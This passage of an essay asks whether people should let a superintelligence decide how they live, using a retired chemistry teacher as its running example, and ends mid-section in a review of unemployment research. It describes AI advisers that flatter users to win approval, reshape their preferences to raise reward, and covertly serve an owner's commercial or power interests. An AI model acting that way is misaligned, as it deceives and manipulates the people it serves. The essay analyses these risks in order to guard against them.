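Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to them whenever feasible. By this principle, programmers should leave as much as possible for the machine to work out, including how to extrapolate people's wishes.

If a superintelligence is much better than people at finding the truth, its programmers could tell it to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom considers this option, which he calls moral rightness. It would spare the programmers from deciding whose wishes to extrapolate and how far, but people might not like the result. For example, if the correct moral theory says that an act is right only if no other act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine might replace humanity with something that feels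 more pleasure from the same amount of matter.

Bostrom therefore considers a less demanding goal, moral permissibility. The machine would choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one that humanity's extrapolated volition preferred. If the instruction made no sense, for example because there are no moral facts, the machine would shut itself down. This goal is more attractive, but it doesn't help if only the best act is permissible, as it is on the pleasure theory. Bostrom suggests that the machine might devote every other galaxy to pleasure and leave ours for people. Even that would be wrong on the pleasure theory, since our galaxy could hold a great deal of pleasure too.

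The teacher would gain little from either goal. Learning the cello and making pots are both permissible, so a machine that aimed at moral permissibility would still have to work out what she would want.

### Whether there is anything to be an expert on

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) based his case for deference on the claim that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, but he limited that claim to "the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Whether ethics is a cognitive pursuit, and whether working out how to spend a life is one too, are questions for metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about.

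Realists think that some things are worthwhile regardless of what anyone wants or believes. If they are right, a machine could be an expert on what is worthwhile, much as it could be an expert on chemistry. But chemists test theories by experiment, while philosophers mostly test theories of value against people's judgements about particular cases. A machine could compare a theory with millions of these judgements and find contradictions that nobody had noticed. Where the judgements conflict, though, it would need some reason to think that one side saw the facts more clearly, and more computing power would not by itself supply one.

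Others think that what is worthwhile for a person depends on her own attitudes. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, classes this view as anti-realist because it bases a person's reasons on her desires rather than on a source of value out in the world. She notes that the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls the same view a form of realism. On this view, the AI would be an expert on the person teaching it, and could in principle know her better than she knows herself.

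Few defenders of this view think the teacher's present desires settle what is good for her, since she may be as badly informed as Fred. In the usual version, which Dorsey describes in the summary of a talk, a person's good is what she would desire with, for example, full information or full experience. He thinks both critics and defenders have missed how many different roles this idealising can play. It might only correct the teacher's mistake about means, as when she learns that the choir she was about to join sings only show tunes. It might also replace her ends, if ten more years of reflection would make her stop caring about music.

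Either view gives the machine a reason to simulate her reflection. If the realists are right, her simulated conclusion is evidence about what is worthwhile, and it could be mistaken. If value depends on her idealised attitudes, her conclusion makes the answer correct. The choice of simulation then matters a great deal, because the machine has nothing else to check the result against.

### Advisers who have lived every life

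Ideal adviser theories define a person's good by the wishes of a perfectly informed version of her. In Peter Railton's version, the adviser says what she would want her ignorant counterpart to want, rather than what she would want for herself. A teacher's fully informed version would have no use for a beginner's cello book, but she might well want the actual teacher to have one.

David Sobel argued against these theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it, and that experience sometimes depends partly on what the person doesn't know. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community may find life there satisfying because she has never seriously imagined anything else. If the adviser lives as a concert cellist first and then joins the community, she will experience it as a cellist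 who gave up performing.

The adviser might instead forget each life before she starts the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But then she has to judge the lives from a new point of view that belongs to none of them, and nothing guarantees that it is the right one. Sobel also suggests that such an adviser might see an ordinary human life as we see life after severe brain damage, and might think her counterpart would be better off dead.

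Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the person should listen to this adviser. Appreciating a quiet life of scholarship takes a different temperament from appreciating a reckless one. An adviser who could appreciate every life would therefore need a personality very unlike the teacher's, and the teacher could reasonably regard her as a well-informed stranger.

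A machine could avoid needing one mind to know every life by running a separate simulation for each life and asking each simulated teacher how it had gone. But if the cellist and the scholar both rate their lives nine out of ten, the machine still has to compare the cellist's nine with the scholar's. It could ask another simulated teacher who knew about both lives, but that teacher would face the same problem as Sobel's adviser.

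### The same experiences in a different order

Even if the teacher's simulated selves all have the same experiences, they may not reach the same conclusion. Suppose that what she should do depends on how much she cares about company as opposed to understanding, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that she starts at exactly 50. Above 50 she would choose to play the cello in a quartet, and below 50 she would study quantum mechanics by herself.

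The machine decides that she needs a year of each to make an informed choice. A year in a quartet moves her halfway from wherever she is to 100, because she makes friends and forgets how much she liked being alone. A year of solitary study moves her halfway to 0.

| Order of the simulated years | Start | After one year | After two years | Life she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet, then study | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Quantum mechanics |
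| Study, then quartet | 50 | 25 | 62.5 | The cello |

Both simulated teachers have full experience of both lives, and neither has made a mistake. Longer reflection doesn't help, at least in this model. If the machine keeps alternating the years, her score settles at about 67 after each year in the quartet and about 33 after each year of study, so the answer depends on when the machine stops. Averaging the two orders gives 50, her starting score.

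The numbers are invented, and real people may become steadier as they gain experience. But even an honest and more intelligent machine would get two different results, though it would calculate each more accurately.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* discusses this kind of dependence as one of several reasons to doubt that idealisation picks out a single answer. He had been inclined to accept that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. His main difficulty is deciding what counts as idealising her. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealised self has to read everything, then she is really an egoist and doesn't know it yet. If the book is a kind of brainwashing, her idealised self should not read it.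 The facts about how the book affects people don't settle which description is right.

She might choose the procedure herself, but she may be as undecided about procedures as about how to live, and her present choice might be a mistake that she would see if she knew more. If she asks which procedure her idealised self would choose, she needs a procedure to identify that self. She also can't rely only on the approval of whoever comes out of a procedure, because successful brainwashing would pass that test.

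Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It tells him that the best possible world is one full of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but he can't understand its reasons. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he does understand. If the attitudes of this idealised self determine what is valuable for him, choosing the puppies is a terrible error. He isn't sure whether this creature has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

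He concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing, and can't discover them all by predicting themselves. He would still consult his idealised selves, but as advisers whose authority he can accept or refuse. If he is right, part of the answer to the teacher's question doesn't exist until she decides, so even a superintelligence couldn't find it for her beforehand.

### Three neighbours and an empty school

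Many decisions about how to live involve other people, and combining their wishes causes further problems even when each person's are clear. The teacher's old school now stands empty. She, her sister and her neighbour have to decide whether to turn it into a concert hall, a swimming pool or a pottery workshop. Suppose the machine has extrapolated each of them without any difficulty, and that these are their idealised preferences, with scores out of ten for how strongly they feel:

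| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Hall (10) | Pool (5) | Workshop (0) |
| Sister | Workshop (10) | Hall (9) | Pool (0) |
| Neighbour | Pool (10) | Workshop (2) | Hall (0) |

The teacher and her sister prefer the hall to the pool, so the hall beats the pool by two votes to one. The pool beats the workshop by the same margin, because the teacher and the neighbour prefer it. But the sister and the neighbour prefer the workshop to the hall, so the workshop beats the hall. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

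If the machine holds two votes in a row, it can make any of the three options win by choosing the order. If the hall faces the pool first, the hall wins and then loses to the workshop. If the pool faces the workshop first, the pool wins and then loses to the hall. If the workshop faces the hall first, the workshop wins and then loses to the pool.

Yudkowsky could reply that his procedure takes the strength of people's wishes into account. Adding up the scores breaks the circle, since the hall gets 19, the pool 15 and the workshop 12. But this assumes that a ten means the same for all three people. If the neighbour feels everything twice as strongly as the others, his scores should count double, and the pool then wins with 25 to the hall's 19. A machine that could read brains might learn a lot about how strongly each person feels, but it would still have to decide what makes one person's feeling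 equal to another's, and whether people who feel more should get more say.

The three might agree if they reflected more. Yudkowsky thinks that many disagreements come from factual mistakes that better information would correct. He also thinks that people's kind wishes reinforce each other, while hateful ones conflict. His examples are Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, and Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other and so want opposite things. This is more plausible for ending wars than for choosing between a pool and a concert hall, because the neighbour may love the teacher and still prefer to swim.

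People can also agree because most of them hate the same minority. Yudkowsky concedes that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He wouldn't add a list of rights to the starting procedure to prevent this, because he doubts that programmers can draw one up without getting several wrong. But he would let them abandon the project before it became irreversible, or appoint a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

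If a judge like this were horrified by the predicted future, it would be hard to tell whether that future was bad or people had improved. Yudkowsky points out that the America of 2000, including some of its moral progress, would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

### Acting only where the answers agree

The best reply to these objections is that a machine doesn't need a complete answer to be useful. All three neighbours might want the school roof repaired and not want the building to become a landfill. The machine could act on both points and leave them to argue about the pool. The teacher's two simulated selves disagree about the cello, but both would regret spending ten years at a slot machine.

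Carlsmith accepts much of this. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as they could. If nearly all of them reject something, he has a good reason to avoid it, even if they disagree about what to do instead. People use vague concepts such as baldness without trouble, so the idea of what someone would want on reflection can be useful without being exact.

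The reply also fits Yudkowsky's original design, which requires more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. This caution is useful for preventing disasters but less helpful to someone who wants a purpose, because she is asking to be steered towards a particular life. A cautious machine might correctly tell the teacher to look after her health, keep seeing her sister and avoid the slot machines, but offer no advice on how to spend the next ten years.

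Even this much agreement depends on which simulations the machine runs. If it gives every simulated teacher the same charming cello tutor, nearly all of them may choose the cello, and their agreement will be evidence only of the tutor's charm. The agreement would be more convincing if the simulated teachers reached the same answer from many different starting points and after hearing the best case for each alternative. The teacher could also ask the machine to show her the simulations in which she chose differently.

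Some people will have clearer answers than others. A man who has wanted to restore old boats since he was nine may end up in a boatyard in every simulation, whatever order his experiences come in. The AI can then give him a definite answer, but he probably already knew it. The people who most want the AI's help are likely to be those whose wishes are still unformed, and their simulated reflections are the most likely to diverge.

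### Reflecting before anything is settled

If simulated reflection can't settle what people should value, people could reflect for themselves before committing to anything permanent. Toby Ord proposes this for humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks people should first make themselves safe from extinction and other irreversible disasters, then take as long as they need to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this period the long reflection. Ordinary life would continue during it, and most people would have other things to do. William MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

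*Time to think about ASI constitutions* discusses the long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition together, as earlier proposals for directing a superintelligence. They have similar aims, but in the long reflection people actually have the arguments. A person who changes her mind knows what changed it and can explain it to someone who disagrees. AI could help a great deal by checking facts, finding contradictions and making the strongest case for views that nobody present holds. People would not be delegating value choices to it as long as they judge the arguments and can reject the conclusion.

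Real reflection also depends on the order in which things happen. If the teacher actually spends a year in a quartet and then a year studying alone, she may prefer quantum mechanics, just as her simulated self did. But she will have lived through those years, and she doesn't have to claim that every better-informed version of her would agree. Humanity's conclusions might likewise depend on who spoke first or which books were popular, which is a reason to keep them open to revision, however long the discussion has lasted.

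To keep decisions open to revision, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after, say, twenty years unless people renew them. If machines were doing most of the thinking, the period could instead end after a certain amount of computation. As a precedent, Forethought describes Intelsat, a multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

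Forethought also proposes delaying the settlement of space and slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. It admits that countries would be tempted to break any agreement to go slowly, and that many of its proposals may be mistaken. Its arrangements would give people more time, but wouldn't guarantee that they used it well. They might spend a century repeating their old disagreements, or allow the machines meant to help them to control which arguments they hear.

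The long reflection also doesn't help the teacher decide what to do now, because she is fifty and can't wait for humanity to finish it. But few of her choices are permanent, so she can use the same method on a smaller scale. She could take cello lessons for two years and arrange for them to stop unless she decides to renew them. Before they end, the machine could remind her why she started and give her the best case for quantum mechanics. She would then decide whether to continue, knowing much more about the cello than when she first asked.

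## How handing over value choices could go wrong

The chemistry teacher's two-year trial of the cello depends on the machine giving her an honest case for quantum mechanics when the lessons end. A machine could identify what would be good for her and still recommend something else because of how its developers trained it or who owns it. Even honest advice could do harm if millions of people relied on it.

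### Advice that earns approval

Developers train today's chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If they trained an adviser the same way, it could go wrong like this:

1. People compare answers and say which they prefer.
2. Developers use the comparisons to build a model that predicts how much people will like an answer.
3. They train the adviser to give answers that this model scores highly.
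4. The adviser learns to please people, which usually means helping them but sometimes means flattering them.

Suppose the teacher has a bad month and asks whether to give up the cello. The machine predicts that if she carries on, she will be glad in a year. But she is tired and would much rather hear that she has already done wonderfully and should follow her heart. If its training rewarded answers like that, the machine will tell her that. This is a failure of faithfulness, because the machine had a better answer and didn't give it.

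*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that people rate an answer after they have read it. A system can therefore raise its rating by changing their minds as well as by answering well. It can flatter them, sound authoritative or leave out inconvenient information. Researchers call the flattery sycophancy, and experiments have found it in current chatbots.

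Collecting the ratings later could help, because by then the teacher may remember the flattery with annoyance. Similarly, a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the site less. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning. But waiting a year for the rating also gives the machine time to change what the teacher wants.

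### Making her easier to please

Preference shaping means changing what people want, intentionally or not, in a way that makes them easier to satisfy or steer. Suppose the machine's only goal is the teacher's satisfaction, which she scores from 0 to 10 each year, and it plans for two years. At present she would score a year of cello practice at 5, because it is hard, and a year of an undemanding music game at 2. The machine can help her with the cello or spend the first year coaxing her towards the game. If it coaxes her, by the second year she loves the game and scores it at 9, and she would score the cello at only 3.

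| How the machine counts her satisfaction | Two years of the cello | Two years of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Each year by what she wants that year | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Both years by what she wanted at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Both years by what she would want after the coaxing | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

A machine that adds up the scores she gives will coax her, because that yields a total of 11 instead of 10. She would be dismayed by this beforehand but grateful afterward. Her scores honestly reflect that she is more satisfied in the second year. Which plan is better depends on whether her earlier or later preferences count.

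Carroll and colleagues give a general model of such cases. The usual mathematical models of AI decisions use one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the machine does. In their model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the machine's actions can change. R<sub>θ</sub> is the reward function that gives her scores in that state. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no plan scores best on every R<sub>θ</sub> she could end up with. The teacher's case is normatively ambiguous because the cello wins by 10 to 4 on her original scores and the game wins by 18 to 6 on her later ones.

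In their own example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. A machine that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shorter planning sometimes helps. A machine that planned only one year ahead would keep the teacher on the cello, which scores 5 that year against 2 for the game, whereas over ten years the game would win by 83 to 50. But clickbait scores best for a system that plans only one step ahead, so no planning period is safe in every case.

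The machine could instead go by what people wanted when it first met them. It would then leave the teacher with her cello. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and win him back whenever he began to doubt. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he will hate the life once he has it. A machine that went by his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he was.

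They compare eight ways of counting and find serious faults in each. One way, in which they include coherent extrapolated volition, is to treat a single set of preferences as the correct one. It works if the designers pick the right set, but then the designers have made the value judgement themselves. The most cautious way lets a machine act only if every version of the person would think the result at least as good as having no machine. This would protect the teacher, whose present self would veto the game, but in many cases it would forbid the machine to do anything.

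Defenders of preference shaping can say that good teachers do it every day. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit. It also argues that no system people interact with is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier than others. The numbers in the table could equally describe a gambler whose adviser gets her interested in gardening. At first she rates slot machines 5 and gardening 2, and a year later she rates gardening 9. Most people would side with her later self. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable.

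So changing what someone wants is not wrong in itself, but that doesn't excuse the machine that coaxed the teacher. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying preferences a system has induced from flourishing, which it links to commitments that people understand, endorse on reflection and can revise. It also asks whether people can refuse or leave. The gambler may have asked for help, and she can see what her adviser is doing. The teacher asked for help with the cello but wasn't told that the machine was steering her towards a game.

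### One owner and millions of users

The company that runs her adviser might also own the game. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shifts people's wishes in a commercially or politically valuable direction. The system then appears to serve those wishes while serving its own objectives.

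The company could make the adviser mention the game slightly more often and more warmly, without ordering it to lie. If the adviser had 50 million users and the change persuaded one in a hundred of them, the game would gain 500,000 players. Each player would have seen only their own conversation, in which the suggestion looked reasonable.

Some owners of a superintelligence might want power more than money. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. If AI could do the work of those people, they could no longer stop a power grab by refusing to help. An owner who also advised everyone on how to live could encourage pastimes that kept people at home and out of politics.

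Competition between companies offers some protection, because people can leave an adviser that serves its owner. But the teacher might never find out that the advice was bad, and a company might win customers by flattering them better. So outsiders who can see many conversations are also needed. Researchers could pose as thousands of invented users and ask the adviser the same questions before and after each update, which would reveal the extra mentions of the game.

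An owner with good intentions would still be choosing for other people. OpenAI's models follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in a set order of priority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company doesn't train them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for a machine to do what the teacher asks, but it helps less when she asks what she should want, because any answer will reflect somebody's view of what is worthwhile.

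### Losing the ability to judge the advice

Suppose the advice is good and nobody tampers with it. The teacher follows it and gets good results, so she spends less time weighing the next piece of advice. After some years she has had so little practice that she can't tell good advice from bad, and she has to trust the machine because she can no longer decide without it.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls this kind of loss capacity dissolution. The work people hand over still gets done well, but they lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct it. One of Yao's examples is a student who hands in a fluent essay but can't explain its central claim. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure any loss of learning. It assumes that AI carries out every task perfectly but has no authority over what the tasks are for. People still have to set ends,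 give reasons, contest decisions, refuse or revise arrangements, and take part in shared practices. The teacher is thinking of giving up the setting of ends.

Yao grants that people have lost many skills, such as navigating by the stars or using a table of logarithms, without much harm. If the machine judges better than the teacher does, she may not need her own judgement either.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 recommendations are bad and that the teacher, while she is still in practice, catches 3 of them, so 2 get past her. Later the machine improves until only 2 in 100 are bad, but by then she is out of practice and catches neither. Two still get past her, so she is no worse off. Then an update goes wrong, or the company changes hands, and 30 in 100 are bad. At her old rate she would have caught 18 of them, but now she catches none and may not notice that anything has changed.

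The comparison with logarithms therefore holds only while the machine stays reliable. It also fails because the machine works from the teacher's own reflection and has less to work from once she stops reflecting, while a calculator gets the right answer whether or not its owner can add. She needn't check everything, though. She could make some choices without help to keep in practice, as pilots do when they sometimes fly by hand. With patient teaching, the machine might even improve her judgment.

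### A town with a thousand cellists

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people with ten possible pursuits, everyone would get 80 units of value from the cello and 79 from each of the other nine. If people chose for themselves, about 100 would take up each pursuit. A machine that told each person which pursuit was best for them would send all 1,000 to the cello. Each recommendation would be correct, but no one would gain more than one unit, and the town would lose its choir, its potters and its viola players.

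Real tastes differ far more than this. A superintelligence that knew people well would give different people different advice, and it might suggest obscure pursuits they would never have found alone. Where several options were nearly equal, it could list them all or pick one at random. This is a convincing reply to the case of the town, because a designer who wanted to avoid 1,000 cellists could easily do so.

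A slower kind of narrowing would be harder to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices spread when people copy them. Practices have always depended on people to carry them on, so a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems come to create and pass on much of culture, the practices that spread may be those that are easy for machines to understand and transmit.

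One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The harm was small, and a single case doesn't show how much machines are changing culture. But advice about how to live could also affect later models through their training data. If people took up the viola only when a machine suggested it, and machines seldom did, later machines would have few accounts of violists to learn from and might suggest the viola even less.

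Unusual ways of life might also survive but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but are marginal within modern states.

Advice that fits each person closely is the best protection against narrowing, but the information it requires can also be used to manipulate people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that a system that has information about someone's values and emotional weak points can also predict which arguments and appeals will work on her. A system that can find the one pursuit that suits the teacher would therefore also be the best able to talk her into the game.

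### Losing influence without anyone deciding to

The main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about how people could lose control of their society without any machine rebelling or anyone choosing to hand over power. It has six steps:

1. People influence the economy, culture and the state, and these broadly give people what they want.
2. Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The rest comes from the fact that these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
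3. When AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Firms that profit from replacing people, for example, can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens.

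In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has been around 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. Governments need to tax workers, so they have a reason to educate workers and listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits could ignore them.

Advice about how to live could contribute to this. The teacher and her neighbours each ask their machines what to do with their days. When the council has to decide what to do with the old school, it asks those machines instead of the residents, because the machines answer faster and more clearly. Builders start designing for what the machines recommend. Each step is sensible, but together they could let machines decide how the town lives without anyone having voted for it.

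Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich or even get richer while they direct less and less of what happens, and a more extreme one, in which they struggle to get land, energy and eventually necessities. The milder outcome would be easy to miss because it could look like the comfortable world that optimists hope for.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this story makes matters worse. Its people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology itself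 does.

There are signs of such resistance. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a poll in which Americans were more hostile to new data centres than to new nuclear power plants. Teslo suspects that complaints about water and electricity express a deeper fear that machines will make people unnecessary, and she doubts that the promise of medical cures will calm it.

Jedlička is right that the slide isn't inevitable. But people resist by striking, boycotting and voting, and the third step of the argument is that automation weakens these methods. A strike by teachers has no force once every pupil has a machine tutor. Resistance will therefore probably work best early, while people still have labour to withdraw. It is also harder to organise against advice than against a data centre, because people chose to use the adviser and most of them like it. Kulveit and colleagues say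 that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

### Assistants that ask questions

Several designs could reduce these dangers. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose a Socratic assistant, which asks people questions to help them reason about moral problems instead of giving them a verdict. If the teacher asked it whether to take up the cello or pottery, it might ask what she missed most after her school let her go. If she said the pupils, it could point out that pottery classes need helpers and ask whether that changed anything. She would keep practising her own judgement and would know the reasons for her choice because she had supplied them.

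Questions can steer people too. "Which would you regret never having tried?" favours the cello, and "Which would you still enjoy on a wet Tuesday in February?" may favour pottery. An assistant could get the answer it wanted by choosing what to ask, and the teacher would be more certain that the idea was her own. She could guard against this by asking the assistant for the hardest question about each option.

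*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for AI moral assistants, with a sample of 360. The Socratic persona did well on reasoning but lacked emotional attunement. The paper recommends using it only when people ask to explore their values, and otherwise using a more balanced persona that serves as an example of virtue. The teacher is exploring her values, so she would get the Socratic persona. But the ratings measure how well each persona plays its part, so they don't show whether anyone who talked to the Socratic one would be living better two years later.

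### Several advisers and a right to leave

The teacher could also consult several machines. If each of three advisers gave bad advice in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together only once in 1,000 cases. But if their developers had trained them on similar data, and a shared flaw misled all three in 8 per cent of cases, they would be wrong together at least 80 times in 1,000. Three advisers with different owners and training are therefore much more useful than three copies of the same one. When their advice differs, she has to decide between them, which keeps her in practice at making choices.

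Trial periods help a teacher with mistakes that she can recognise afterwards. They do little against preference shaping, because if the adviser had gradually changed what she wanted over a year, she would happily renew. Carroll and colleagues note a similar problem with updating a machine's model of what a person wants, since someone whose preferences the machine has already changed may confirm the new ones. She could write down beforehand what would count as failure and leave the note with her sister. She could also spend a month without the adviser before deciding whether to renew.

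A right to withdraw has to work in practice. Yao argues that people don't have a meaningful choice if opting out brings delays, worse service or suspicion. These penalties could arise even if no law stopped people from leaving. If a teacher had no machine, but the council, the clinic and her friends all arranged things through theirs, she would be at a disadvantage, like someone who goes to court without a lawyer.

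### What the developers' rules say

Two large developers publish rules that deal with some of these dangers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also to consider their long-term flourishing. It warns against flattery and against encouraging people to rely on Claude when this isn't good for them. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve needs a different kind of help.

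This rule makes sense for code but is harder to apply to the teacher. Her conclusions on reflection may depend on what she has experienced, and the machine may have influenced them. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects they would be upset to discover. After a year of coaxing, the teacher wouldn't be upset, so to catch preference shaping, the machine would have to ask whether she would have been upset before the coaxing began.

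The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. That would be valuable if it worked, but Anthropic, which might ask for such help, also trains Claude.

OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to the user's instructions. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. It also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time that does her no good. On flattery, The Decoder quotes an earlier version that called for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". These rules seem less likely than Anthropic's to produce a machine that overrules the teacher for her own good, but more likely to produce one that keeps her occupied because she asked it to.

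Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs may depart from the constitution's ideals. OpenAI says that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model behaves differently in new situations. OpenAI staff have published a set of tests meant to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Tests built from short scenarios can catch flattery, but they would probably miss a machine that took two years to change what somebody wanted. To detect such a change, researchers would have to record what people want before they start taking advice and compare it with what they want years later.

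## Studies of people whose work is not needed

Nobody has lived under total automation, but many people have been unable to find work, and others have had enough money to stop working. Keynes relied on his impressions of the idle rich, but later researchers have had much better evidence, including randomized trials that gave people jobs or money. Their results seem to conflict, because unemployment makes many people miserable, while retirement does most people little harm and may give some a stronger sense of purpose.

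### A village that lost its factory

Marienthal, a village in Lower Austria, depended on a single textile factory. When it shut down in the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the early 1930s and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (The Unemployed of Marienthal) in 1933. Their team recorded what families ate and spent, asked residents to write down how they passed each hour, and timed how fast people walked along the main street.

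The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the library, although it had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly and kept stopping, and when they filled in their time sheets they could hardly say what they had done all morning. Other research from the Depression found similar effects. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) mentions a 1938 review of more than a hundred studies, which concluded that unemployment made people apathetic rather than politically radical, and took away their purpose, their confidence and the structure of their days.

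Women who had worked in the factory still had households to run, so Jahoda and her colleagues regarded them as unpaid rather than unemployed. But *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one of these women as saying that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money", because she hardly felt alive between her own four walls. Her family presumably needed her as much as ever, so she was missing something besides being needed.

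Jahoda later developed a theory of what that might be. Pay is the obvious benefit of a job, which psychologists who use her theory call the manifest benefit. She thought employment also has five latent benefits, which people get whether or not they took the job for them:

- It structures their time.
- It keeps them active.
- It brings them into contact with people outside the family.
- It involves them in a collective purpose, so that they feel useful.
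- It gives them a recognised place in society.

The chemistry teacher could get several of these from a choir, where she would rehearse every Thursday, meet people and have something to practise. It might also give her a collective purpose, since the altos need each other to perform. Recognition would be harder to replace, at least while people still ask strangers what they do for a living.

The Marienthal study can't show how much each benefit matters, or even how much all five matter compared with pay. The villagers were poor as well as idle, and hunger alone may make people walk slowly and stop reading. Jahoda and her colleagues also had no similar village with a working factory for comparison.

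### How much distress unemployment causes

Later research has included far more people. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at a single time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, unemployed people were 0.51 standard deviations more distressed than employed people. If distress follows a bell curve, about 70 per cent of the unemployed are more distressed than the average employed person. About 34 per cent of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of the employed.

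Paul and Moser found that studies that followed people over time, together with natural experiments, supported the view that unemployment itself causes distress. They also found that distressed people were more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to find new ones, but these effects were weak. The harm from unemployment was greater for men than for women, and for manual workers than for office workers.

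Unemployment doubles the risk of psychological problems, but about two-thirds of the unemployed people had none by this measure. The averages also combine people who had lost a career they loved with people who were glad to be rid of a bad job.

It is less clear how far money would protect people. Paul and Moser found more harm in countries with weak protection for the unemployed and in those with unequal incomes. But another meta-analysis, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), found across 104 studies that the size of people's unemployment benefits made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. Countries with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, so neither result settles whether the teacher's public income would keep her from becoming depressed. To find out, researchers would have to give some people a job and others the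 same money without one.

### A job compared with the same amount of cash

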